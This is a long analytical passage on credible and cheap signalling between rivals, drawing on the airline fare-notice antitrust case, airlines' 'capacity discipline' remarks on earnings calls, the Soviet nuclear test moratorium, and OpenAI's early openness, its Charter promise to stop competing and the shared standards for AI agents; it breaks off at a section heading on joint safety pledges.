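The airlines argued in their defence that their pricing practices had benefited travellers, and many people outside the industry agreed that advance notice was useful. In *US v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co* (1993), the judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the court had received over 700 comments on the settlement with United and USAir, and that the overwhelming majority opposed it. When the other airlines settled, the only comment came from Michael London, a Texas traveller who owned shares in one of the airlines. He wrote that his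 travel agent used to look for cheaper fares that would start later, so that he could plan his trips around them. The government replied in a second filing, also called *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), that these fares changed so often during negotiations, and so often never went on sale, that travellers could not rely on them.

According to the Department's figures, ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases a fare was still on sale 15 or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13% it ended before that date. Some travellers may still have benefited, as London believed he had. But an airline that wanted to help people plan would presumably have tried to get most of the dates right.

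The effect of losing the notices is a better test of whether travellers needed them. By March 1994, the airlines had been following the new rules for more than a year. Travel agents told the Los Angeles Times, in *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994), that few customers had complained of paying more as a result, and the president of one agency called the earlier fears "totally unwarranted". This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from a group that had protested against the change.

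Airlines originally filed advance notices of fare changes for a federal regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which required them until the late 1970s so that it could review the changes. The airlines kept filing notices after the Board stopped regulating fares, and by then competitors were reading them most closely. The Department gave this history as one reason for bringing a civil case rather than a criminal one, because it would have made it harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines intended to fix prices.

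The settlement banned first ticket dates entirely. An airline could still give a last ticket date if it had advertised the date to the public or was matching another airline's fare. The settlement also banned fares that airlines published only to communicate their plans, and codes that did nothing except link fares or draw attention to them. General statements, such as a warning that higher costs would push up fares, remained legal as long as they gave no dates and no amounts for particular routes.

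Airlines could still signal with real fares. In a letter attached to the settlement, the Department confirmed that an airline could raise fares on a Friday and withdraw the increase on Sunday if competitors hadn't matched it. An airline could also cut fares on a route important to a rival and withdraw the cuts after a day or two. The Department accepted these practices because travellers could buy tickets at the new fares. An airline that raised fares first would risk losing customers for at least 24 hours.

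The settlement thus replaced free signals with ones that cost airlines money, though perhaps not much. Tom Parsons, the editor of a magazine about air fares, complained that airlines were testing fare increases on weekends, when they sold few tickets. Much later, at the trial over JetBlue's planned merger with Spirit, the Department's main economic expert testified that airlines were still using ATPCO to signal to each other. Air Freight News describes a practice called "flashing", in which an airline changes a fare and quickly cancels the change.

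### Talk of "capacity discipline"

Executives of listed US companies usually hold a quarterly earnings call to discuss results with financial analysts and reporters. The calls are officially for investors, but competitors can read the transcripts. In the 2000s and 2010s, airline executives often used the calls to praise "capacity discipline", which means limiting the number of seats on offer. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2021) investigated whether this talk helped airlines cut seats together.

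Three researchers collected 520 call transcripts from 11 airlines, covering the end of 2002 to the end of 2016. They marked every transcript containing the phrase "capacity discipline", then used software to find others that mentioned capacity together with demand or GDP. All three read these 248 transcripts and marked the 105 that they all thought expressed the same idea. In one, a 2008 call, Alaska Airlines said the industry needed "a proportionate reduction in capacity across all carriers in any given market". It added that it would make some cuts, see what competitors did and reverse the cuts if it lost ground. Other statements were more ambiguous, such as a promise to be disciplined in matching capacity to demand. The researchers counted these too, reasoning that including innocent remarks would make an effect harder to find.

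The older "legacy" airlines, such as American, Delta and United, talked about capacity discipline in 41% of their calls, far more often than low-cost airlines did. The study therefore looked at what happened on routes served by at least two legacy airlines when all of those airlines had mentioned capacity discipline in their latest calls.

Aryal and colleagues could therefore compare routes. Suppose Delta and American both talk about discipline in a given quarter but United does not. Delta's call is the same for all its routes, but a route it shares only with American is served entirely by airlines that talked about discipline, while a route it shares with United is not. If Delta is cutting flights everywhere because fuel is expensive, both routes should be affected. Aryal and colleagues adjusted for each airline's overall changes in each quarter, its usual number of seats on each route and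 trends at each airport.

When all the legacy airlines on a route had talked about capacity discipline, each airline there offered 2.02% fewer seats on average over the following months. The reduction was 1.5% after a stricter adjustment for which airlines served the route. For comparison, the average change in capacity was 3.67% on routes where the legacy airlines could have talked about capacity discipline but didn't all do it. Fares were about 0.6% higher when all of them talked about it, although that estimate is less certain.

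The innocent explanation was that executives were telling investors about cuts they had already decided to make. If so, an airline should offer fewer seats after it talks about discipline, whatever its competitors say. Aryal and colleagues looked at several situations in which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Who talked about capacity discipline | Change in an airline's seats |
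|---|---|
| Every legacy airline on a route with at least two | 2.02% fewer |
| Only the airline itself | 1.72% more |
| All the legacy airlines except one | No clear change |
| All the legacy airlines except the airline itself | No clear change |
| An airline with no competitors on the route | No clear change when compared only with other such routes |

The second and last rows are hard to explain if executives were simply announcing their own plans to investors. The fourth row addresses another possibility, that the airlines were honestly sharing bad news about demand. If they were, an airline that heard such news from all its competitors should have cut seats even if it had said nothing itself. The study found no sign of this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a cut of about 1.5%.

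Investors may still have cared about these remarks. Shareholders gain when airlines offer fewer seats and charge more, so an airline could use the same remarks to please investors and to invite competitors to join in. The tests are evidence against the idea that the remarks were meant only to inform investors.

Aryal and colleagues warn that their results are not proof of collusion, because airlines chose when to talk. The effect also disappeared when they grouped airports by city, apparently because of New York and Washington, which have three airports each. When they left out those two cities, the results were similar to the original ones. The study is good evidence that rivals were part of the audience, but a court would want more.

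The Justice Department was reportedly investigating the airlines over capacity in 2015, and passengers sued. American settled their case in 2018 without admitting wrongdoing, and told Fortune (2018) that it had "dramatically increased" its domestic capacity during the period in question. That may well be true, but an airline can grow overall and still offer 2% fewer seats on certain routes than it otherwise would have.

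### Legal tests for public signals

Competition authorities judge whether a public announcement was really meant for competitors mainly by asking whether its details are useful to rivals but useless to customers. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that publicly telling rivals to raise prices or cut capacity is likely to have much the same effect as telling them privately. The exception is when a company can show that customers benefit from the information. Informing investors isn't a good enough reason to reveal sensitive plans to competitors, because investors gain from collusion at customers' expense.

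The guidelines also suggest asking whether a company facing real competition would have published the information. Companies normally have good reason to hide their plans for prices and capacity, so publishing them is a warning sign. General discussion of regulation or health and safety standards is usually acceptable, which matters for AI developers that want to discuss safety.

The Commission had already applied similar reasoning to container shipping. From 2009, shipping companies regularly announced price increases on their websites and in the press. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Can public price announcements be an invitation to collude*, these announcements gave the route, the planned date and the size of the increase, but not the final price. A customer who reads that a price will rise by $500 per container still doesn't know what the company will charge, but a competitor learns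 how big an increase the company wants and when. The increases were also not binding. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) explains the Commission's concern that announcing them weeks ahead allowed the companies to align their prices.

The case ended in July 2016, when 14 companies promised to stop announcing increases only as an amount or percentage. FreightWaves' *European Commission adopts decision in price signaling case* (2016) reports that the new rules would also bind companies to the prices they announced. Binding prices are useful to customers and harder for companies to use to test reactions. The European Commission (2016) accepted the commitments without finding an infringement, so the decision does not establish that the companies broke the law.

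In the United States, a public message can be illegal even if no rival responds. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which published coupon booklets that came with newspapers. On an earnings call in 2004, its chief executive had described how the company would end a price war with its only major rival, News America. Valassis would stop trying to win back market share and would quote higher prices to News America's customers, but it would cut prices again if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Commission alleged that this was an invitation to collude, and that Valassis had no legitimate business reason to give so much detail. Investors had an interest in the company's strategy, but they didn't need to know the exact conditions under which it would stop cutting prices.

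A company can address a sincere message to its rivals without feeling any goodwill towards them. Suppose two airlines would each earn 10 on a route if both charged high fares, and 6 if both charged low ones. A friendly airline would like both to charge more. So would a hostile airline that counts half of its rival's profit as a loss to itself, because high fares are worth 10 − 5 = 5 to it and low fares 6 − 3 = 3. Either type would propose an increase, so the proposal has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The rival learns what fares the sender wants, but almost nothing about whether the sender is hostile.

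## The Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

The airlines' fare notices looked like information for travellers but carried messages to competitors. A few years earlier, American officials had faced the reverse problem with the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. It looked like publicity, and many of them concluded that it was only publicity.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August that year, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would end on 1 January 1986 unless the United States joined it. President Ronald Reagan declined, and the United States kept testing throughout, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times. The last extension, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, ran to the start of 1987. The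 Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after a pause of almost 19 months.

Gorbachev had some reason to hope for a better reply. When an earlier Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped testing in 1958, the United States joined him five months later. The talks that followed eventually led to the 1963 treaty in which the two countries and Britain agreed to test only underground.

### Why American officials called it propaganda

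Starting the moratorium on Hiroshima Day guaranteed press coverage, and Soviet leaders may well have expected the United States to refuse to join. In 1984 an American research centre had proposed a worldwide test ban to Reagan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the State Department replied that it doubted anyone could verify a ban, and that testing helped keep the American deterrent credible. The centre then wrote to Moscow to suggest a moratorium.

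American officials also suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and didn't need more for a while. Reagan argued that the United States still had to carry out tests that the Soviets had already done, according to *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. If so, even a hostile Soviet government would have lost little by stopping. The number of tests gives this argument only modest support. The Soviet Union carried out 10 in 1985 before the halt and 24 in the last ten months of 1987, so it doesn't seem to have rushed through an unusual number beforehand. But a few important tests might have been enough, and some of the 1987 tests may have been delayed by the halt.

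By August 1986, the halt was probably starting to win support in Congress and among American allies, according to *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff* (1986). Matlock, a White House specialist on the Soviet Union, expected it to remain a "centerpiece of the Soviet propaganda offensive". Analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, or FBIS (1986), which monitored foreign media for the US government, thought Gorbachev had aimed the latest extension mainly at Western critics of Reagan's refusal to join.

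Those who thought the moratorium was aimed partly at Western opinion were right. On 8 December 1986, five senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret memo on how to end it. Their *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), later published by the Wilson Center, praised the moratorium's political value and discussed how to keep the credit for it. It recommended announcing the end on a Thursday, because Western media covered world events most fully at the end of the week.

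According to *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), the Reagan administration wanted to develop new nuclear weapons and therefore tried to reduce the moratorium's political effect. When officials publicly dismissed the halt, they were speaking partly to Congress and to allies who might otherwise have pressed them to join it, so their statements are poor evidence of what they believed. Matlock's note is better evidence because he was advising colleagues.

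### Evidence that it was also meant for Washington

The secret memo also contains some of the best evidence that the halt was more than a show. Its signatories noted that the United States had carried out 23 tests during the moratorium, and warned that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. They were not writing to impress Western readers. They wanted to resume testing, so they may have exaggerated the harm, but they would have had little to complain about if the halt had not hindered the military.

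They also proposed that the Soviet Union wait for the first American test of 1987 before resuming, and offer to stop again whenever the United States did. This is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a government that expected a refusal could safely have made the same offer. FBIS analysts had already noticed unusual efforts to justify the halt to Soviet citizens and signs of pressure to resume testing. Those efforts would have been unnecessary if everyone at home had seen the halt as a propaganda victory with no drawbacks.

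Publicity can spoil a message that would have been credible in private. Besides announcing the moratorium publicly, Gorbachev approached Reagan directly in a letter sent on 5 December 1985. He offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as a ploy, now began to listen. The more direct approach may have helped, but the offer was also new, since Soviet governments had refused for 25 years to let foreigners look around their most sensitive military sites.

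American officials had suggested that the Soviets might be carrying out small tests in secret at their main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, knew of this charge, and in October 1985 he suggested to Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, that a credible third party might check. Von Hippel found an interested seismologist at the US Geological Survey, but the administration would not let the agency take part. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, took on the project instead.

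On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. American researchers opened the first one in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans for permanent instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, which could detect explosions on the site as small as a few tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

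The stations were better evidence than the halt alone, because they would have harmed a government that was secretly testing there far more than one that was not. They also departed greatly from earlier Soviet policy. In 1962, talks on banning underground tests failed partly because President Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three.

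Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, had strongly opposed letting in foreigners for the project. Gorbachev afterwards suggested to Velikhov that they should not go ahead, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." This second-hand story is good evidence that allowing the stations was politically difficult, since nobody would have fought over an empty gesture. Gorbachev was apparently ready to give way, and may have gone through with the project partly because the scientists had moved so fast.

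The stations could not remove every doubt. On 1 August 1986, instruments picked up a disturbance near the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Seismologists showed that it was an earthquake, as the earth scientist Peter Smith reported, but they did not publish their analysis until 1989.

NRDC reported that several moderate members of the House thought the project might signal a real change in Soviet attitudes to verification. The administration resisted that conclusion. On 8 August 1986, the House voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest American tests, but negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn. NRDC was hardly a neutral observer, and it was energetically publicising the project on television and in lecture halls. But the administration got the same seismic evidence from the stations as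 everyone else.

The administration made its own offers, and Soviet leaders discounted those too. In August 1985, Reagan invited a Soviet team to watch a nuclear test in Nevada, but the Soviets did not accept, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. The administration later told Soviet seismologists that they could visit the planned station sites in Nevada only if they also watched a test and a demonstration of an American device for measuring explosions. Each government offered the kind of openness that suited its policy. Inviting observers to a test fit a policy of continuing to test under existing limits, while putting seismometers around a silent test site fit a policy of ending tests.

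### Acts that changed American beliefs

In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had earlier refused any such deal without limits on American missile defence, but he dropped that condition. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the treaty's inspection rules as new to arms control. They included continuous monitoring of missile factories on both sides. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that his government had insisted on monitoring a factory in Utah.

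A year later, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and remove 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. He did not make this conditional on any American cuts.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why such acts were persuasive. In his theory, security-seeking states prefer to return cooperation, while expansionist states prefer to exploit it. Trust is the belief that the other side is security-seeking. Two states that don't trust each other can first cooperate on something modest, at some risk of being cheated, before they face a more important choice. Their actions reveal which kind of state each one is if security-seeking states are more willing than expansionist ones to take risks for lasting cooperation.

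The first step has to be the right size. Suppose being trusted would be worth 4 to a security-seeking Soviet Union, because the arms race would end, and 5 to an expansionist one, because it could exploit an unwary opponent. These values and the losses given below are hypothetical.

| Gesture | Cost if security-seeking | Cost if expansionist | Who would make it to gain trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing nuclear tests | 0.5 | 1 | Both types |
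| Scrapping a class of missiles under inspection | 2 | 6 | Only the security-seeking type |
| Scrapping most of the army | 8 | 20 | Neither type |

Kydd considers the INF treaty the first important costly signal of the period. Missiles that threatened Western Europe and tanks stationed near its border would have been especially useful to an expansionist government. Gorbachev gave them up, which an expansionist leader would have avoided doing. Kydd argues that a series of such steps eventually reassured even very suspicious observers.

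Keren Yarhi-Milo, another political scientist, disputes this kind of explanation in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three periods, including Reagan's second term. She agrees that Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 required too little sacrifice to count as strong signals, and that the INF treaty helped to change Reagan's mind. But Reagan also relied heavily on his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. He was also struck when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive permission to leave the Soviet Union, a comparatively small sacrifice for the Soviet government.

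Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same concessions but did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the INF treaty nor the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to Soviet weapons. They thought the treaty left the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war intact. After the 1988 speech, they did not revise their view of the military balance until the promised cuts were under way in late 1989.

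Yarhi-Milo's evidence is compatible with Kydd's claim about which acts ought to persuade a careful observer. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that observers were persuaded because the acts were costly.

In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studies nine cases of Soviet reassurance and argues that American policymakers believed a signal when they could see Soviet leaders risking their own political position, for instance by defying the military. The seismic stations involved that kind of risk, but most of it was invisible to American officials, who could see the seismometers but not the argument in the Politburo.

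### What a receiver loses by ignoring public gestures

Gorbachev's 1988 speech to the UN General Assembly was highly public, yet it was stronger evidence than the moratorium because a hostile government would have had to give up more to carry out what it promised. Publicity therefore cannot explain why the moratorium was a weak signal. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive show that Gorbachev prepared the speech, which also addressed the whole world, partly to engage the next American president, George H. W. Bush, whose advisers were more sceptical of him than Reagan's had been.

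An appeal to foreign voters can also reach their government. If Gorbachev sincerely wanted the United States to stop testing, Congress was an obvious place to look for help after Reagan refused. Von Hippel thinks the moratorium and the seismic stations had a large effect on Congress. In 1992, after years of growing pressure, Congress passed a law to phase out American tests as long as other countries did not test. The end of the Cold War presumably helped too.

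American officials had a similar argument over Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. According to the National Security Archive, some thought it was just more propaganda, while Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, took it seriously. Von Hippel points out that the INF treaty and a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons fulfilled the first of the plan's three stages.

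A receiver who ignores several pieces of weak evidence can lose a good deal. Suppose an American official in 1985 thought there was a 20% chance that Gorbachev's government was conciliatory, and that a conciliatory government would keep up a long testing halt with probability 0.6 and a hostile one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the halt should raise the official's confidence to 33%. If a conciliatory government that had stopped testing would also admit foreign seismologists with probability 0.4, and a hostile one with probability 0.2, then admitting them should raise the official's confidence to 50%. An official who dismissed both acts as theatre would still be at 20%. Even at 50%, disarming on trust would be rash, but there would be a strong case for finding out what else Gorbachev would accept.

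Matlock's note shows how a sceptic could do that. While calling the moratorium propaganda, he noticed that Gorbachev had said little about American missile defence, and wondered whether it was becoming less of an obstacle. He was early, since a summit in Iceland failed over that issue two months later, but Gorbachev dropped the condition for the INF treaty the following year. Matlock also listed what would show that Gorbachev was serious: reducing nuclear weapons, ending the war in Afghanistan, and accepting better verification so that two existing treaties limiting tests could take effect. (Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, added by hand, "Moratorium on unrealistic proposals.")

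Matlock had doubted the moratorium, but he had listed in advance what would change his mind, so he could learn from what Gorbachev did next. By the end of 1990, Gorbachev had done everything on the list. Weinberger treated even acts that required sacrifice as irrelevant to Soviet intentions, so he had little way to tell whether those intentions had changed.

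## OpenAI's early openness and its promise to stop competing

The Soviet memo that would have settled part of the argument over the test moratorium stayed secret while the argument mattered. Many of the OpenAI founders' early emails became public much sooner, through a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor. The emails help explain OpenAI's early openness about its research and its later promise to stop competing in certain circumstances, both of which looked like goodwill towards other AI developers.

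### Sharing research to attract researchers

OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. In its launch statement, quoted in Fortune (2015), it promised to encourage its researchers to publish, to share any patents with the world and to "freely collaborate" with other institutions. Other developers could easily have taken this as an offer of cooperation, since a lab that publishes its work lets competitors use it for free.

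The founders' emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that they were mainly thinking about hiring. Three weeks before the launch, co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the announcement should appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted OpenAI to look like a neutral group that cared about humanity winning, which he thought was the best way to build a leading institution. Musk also wanted to win over the general public, and he suggested announcing $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On 8 December he wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

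OpenAI needed something besides money to offer recruits. In February 2016 its founding researchers were earning $275,000 a year plus some stock, while Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. On the day OpenAI launched, Sam Altman, another co-founder, heard that Google's AI lab DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. He proposed raises, but said the recruits were in good spirits because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. According to PC Gamer, Musk later testified that hiring Ilya Sutskever away from Google had ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page.

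On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk to object to OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-sourcing AI, or releasing it for anyone to use and modify. He said this would not solve the safety problem and might be very dangerous, and he linked to a blog post arguing the same. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread from the trial documents. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

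This was a quick reply about safety that mentioned recruitment only in passing. But recruitment was the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing everything in the meantime, and it fits what Musk and Brockman had written before the launch. It was probably not the founders' only motive. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in a draft answer for a Wired fact checker that giving away research was best for the world in the short term, but might not be later. That is close to what Sutskever had told his colleagues, but it leaves out recruitment.

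OpenAI (2024) published the January email in response to Musk's lawsuit, as evidence that he had known its mission did not require it to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The main text of its post cut off Sutskever's sentence before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI also posted the emails themselves, and VentureBeat quoted the sentence in full, so OpenAI wasn't hiding the remark.

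Musk and OpenAI were still arguing about openness at the 2026 trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer replied that the founding charter had required OpenAI to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The jury did not have to decide which audience OpenAI had been trying to impress in 2015.

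In private, the founders had high enmity towards DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). An observer who took OpenAI's openness as a sign of low enmity would have been badly wrong.

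Openness did have a drawback for OpenAI. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", since Google could easily copy its advances and use them on a larger scale. A hostile lab would mind helping rivals more than a friendly one would, so openness could have been a costly signal if it had not also attracted recruits. Suppose a friendly lab loses 1 by helping rivals, a hostile lab loses 3, and either gains 2 from the rivals' goodwill. Only the friendly lab would share its research. If sharing also attracts researchers worth another 2, the hostile lab comes out ahead by 1 and shares too.

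Google and DeepMind do not seem to have been fooled. Hassabis thought the policy was dangerous. In May 2016, Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping any AI proprietary was wrong. Brockman told Musk he planned to say that OpenAI had no problem with companies doing so. The private message OpenAI planned for its rival was therefore more reassuring than its public image.

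OpenAI also held back work that might help a rival. Brockman testified that the company decided not to open-source its system for playing the video game Dota 2 partly because DeepMind was attempting something similar and "had nothing" yet (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

Releasing technology can even be a way to attack competitors. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do it before Stability AI, a start-up known for open models, or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (Willison, 2026). Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes messages from the same year in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source work didn't go far enough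 to "really hurt" Stability. Mira Murati, another executive, objected to rushing out a model just because Stability was about to release one. Someone who saw only the free model could not have told which of these motives lay behind it.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that told the public it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. The Charter also made a promise that seems to be addressed to rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this promise because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

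The promise could have made a race safer, because a leading developer would have less to fear from slowing down if it could count on its closest rival to drop out. But the developer would have to trust the promise before slowing down, and the Charter gave it little basis for that trust.

OpenAI said the trigger would typically be something like "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and that it would work out the details case by case. Nobody can measure such a chance directly. Two experts who had seen the same results might put it at 20% and 70%, and the leading developer would probably keep most of the relevant results secret. To show that it had met the condition, the developer might have to reveal its best work to OpenAI. If OpenAI then decided the developer was not value-aligned, OpenAI could keep competing, using what it had just learned.

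The Charter also left open who would judge a rival's values, so presumably OpenAI would. Seven months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed with Musk that the head of DeepMind might become a dictator. DeepMind was the rival OpenAI's founders most feared would build AGI first, and they may never have thought it would qualify for their help.

What such a promise reveals about a lab depends largely on who decides whether the lab must step aside. Suppose a lab gains 1 from making the promise, because recruits and the public like it, and there is a 10% chance that a deserving rival gets close to AGI. A friendly lab would lose 5 by stepping aside, and a hostile lab would lose 20. If an independent panel made an enforceable decision, the expected loss would be 0.5 for the friendly lab and 2 for the hostile one, so only the friendly lab would make the promise. If each lab judged for itself,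 the hostile lab could always find fault with its rival's values. Its expected loss would then be zero, so both labs would make the promise.

Rivals could not check much either. Until another project came close to AGI, OpenAI would behave the same way whether or not it meant to keep its word. After that, a rival could see whether OpenAI was sending help or still releasing products, but it would be harder to tell whether OpenAI had stopped training new models in private. The Charter also provided no penalty for a breach. OpenAI's own staff were perhaps the most likely to impose one, by quitting, especially if the promise had helped persuade them to join. If so, any force the promise had came from its audience among recruits.

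There appears to be no public report that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. It is known to have come closest to joining with a leading rival in November 2023, just after its board fired Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, then a board member, testified in 2025 that the board had discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He didn't know which side had suggested it. He said Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

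Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic. Asked why, he answered, "I just didn't want to." The other directors were more supportive. One of them, Helen Toner, testified at the trial that a merger had been worth considering among a "set of difficult options", Lopatto (2026) reported. The proposal seems to have come out of the leadership crisis, and nothing suggests that the directors thought Anthropic was about to build AGI, so it is only a loose test of the promise to stop competing. A merger under a rival's leadership would also go further than the Charter required. Still, the episode shows how much can depend on who is in charge. By Sutskever's account, Toner also told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. He disagreed, and within days the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman.

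In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles*, a new statement of what OpenAI stands for (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) noticed that it did not mention stepping aside for another project. By June, OpenAI's public policy agenda described these principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it was withdrawing the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it. That November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, and wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

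That argument could be an innocent reason for leaving the promise out. If every developer helped the leader, the leader could end up with enormous power, and Altman has written that the solution is for "no one to have the ring", referring to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. A less flattering explanation is money. In 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit that depended on donations, but by the time of the trial it was worth $852 billion. Stepping aside would have cost its investors a fortune. A friendly company might have dropped the promise for either reason, so its absence from the new principles is weak evidence that OpenAI has become more hostile.

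### Shared standards for AI agents

In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took a joint step aimed at a different audience. With the payments company Block, they placed three technologies for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, under a new Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects shared by many companies. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions that programmers give to coding agents. Block contributed goose, an agent that anyone can use and modify.

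Standards like these save customers and software developers a great deal of work. Suppose there are 5 AI products and 1,000 tools, such as calendars and databases. If each product connects to tools in its own way, people have to build 5,000 connections. With a common standard, each product and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 1,005. Customers can also switch from one AI product to another without rebuilding everything, which makes them more willing to invest in agents.

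A company that is hostile to a rival still has good reason to join a shared standard. Suppose the standard raises the company's profit by *a* and the rival's by *b*, and the company counts a fraction *k* of the rival's gain as a loss to itself. It should join if *a* is greater than *kb*. If the two companies gain equally, it should join at any *k* below 1. Staying out may also leave it worse off than it was before the standard. If competitors' agents work with all 1,000 tools and its own work with only 200, it will lose customers.

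Joining would be better evidence of low enmity if the rival stood to gain much more. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 6, a company would join only if *k* were below one third. Anthropic was probably not in that position when it gave up sole control of a protocol that was already popular. OpenAI had adopted the protocol in March 2025, so Anthropic had little exclusive advantage left to lose. Anthropic also stood to gain if neutral ownership persuaded more companies to build tools for the protocol, since its own models could then use those tools.

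Companies can also use standards to get ahead. In the 2022 messages that Heath quotes, Murati complained that OpenAI was missing a chance to "set standards" with a fast-growing group of developers. She thought that getting its technology to as many people as possible would help it keep its lead and reduce competition. Her message shows that someone at OpenAI saw no conflict between setting standards and beating rivals, but she wrote it three years before the foundation existed, so we can't infer from it why OpenAI joined.

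The standards are easier to rely on than the Charter promise because the companies profit from keeping to them. Keeping the Charter promise would have required OpenAI to give up the race when winning mattered most. A company that abandons a popular standard immediately makes its own product less useful, and its customers will notice. Anthropic can therefore expect OpenAI to keep supporting the shared protocol as long as customers want tools that work with every agent, even if the two companies detest each other.

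## Joint safety pledges and standards bodies offered to governments

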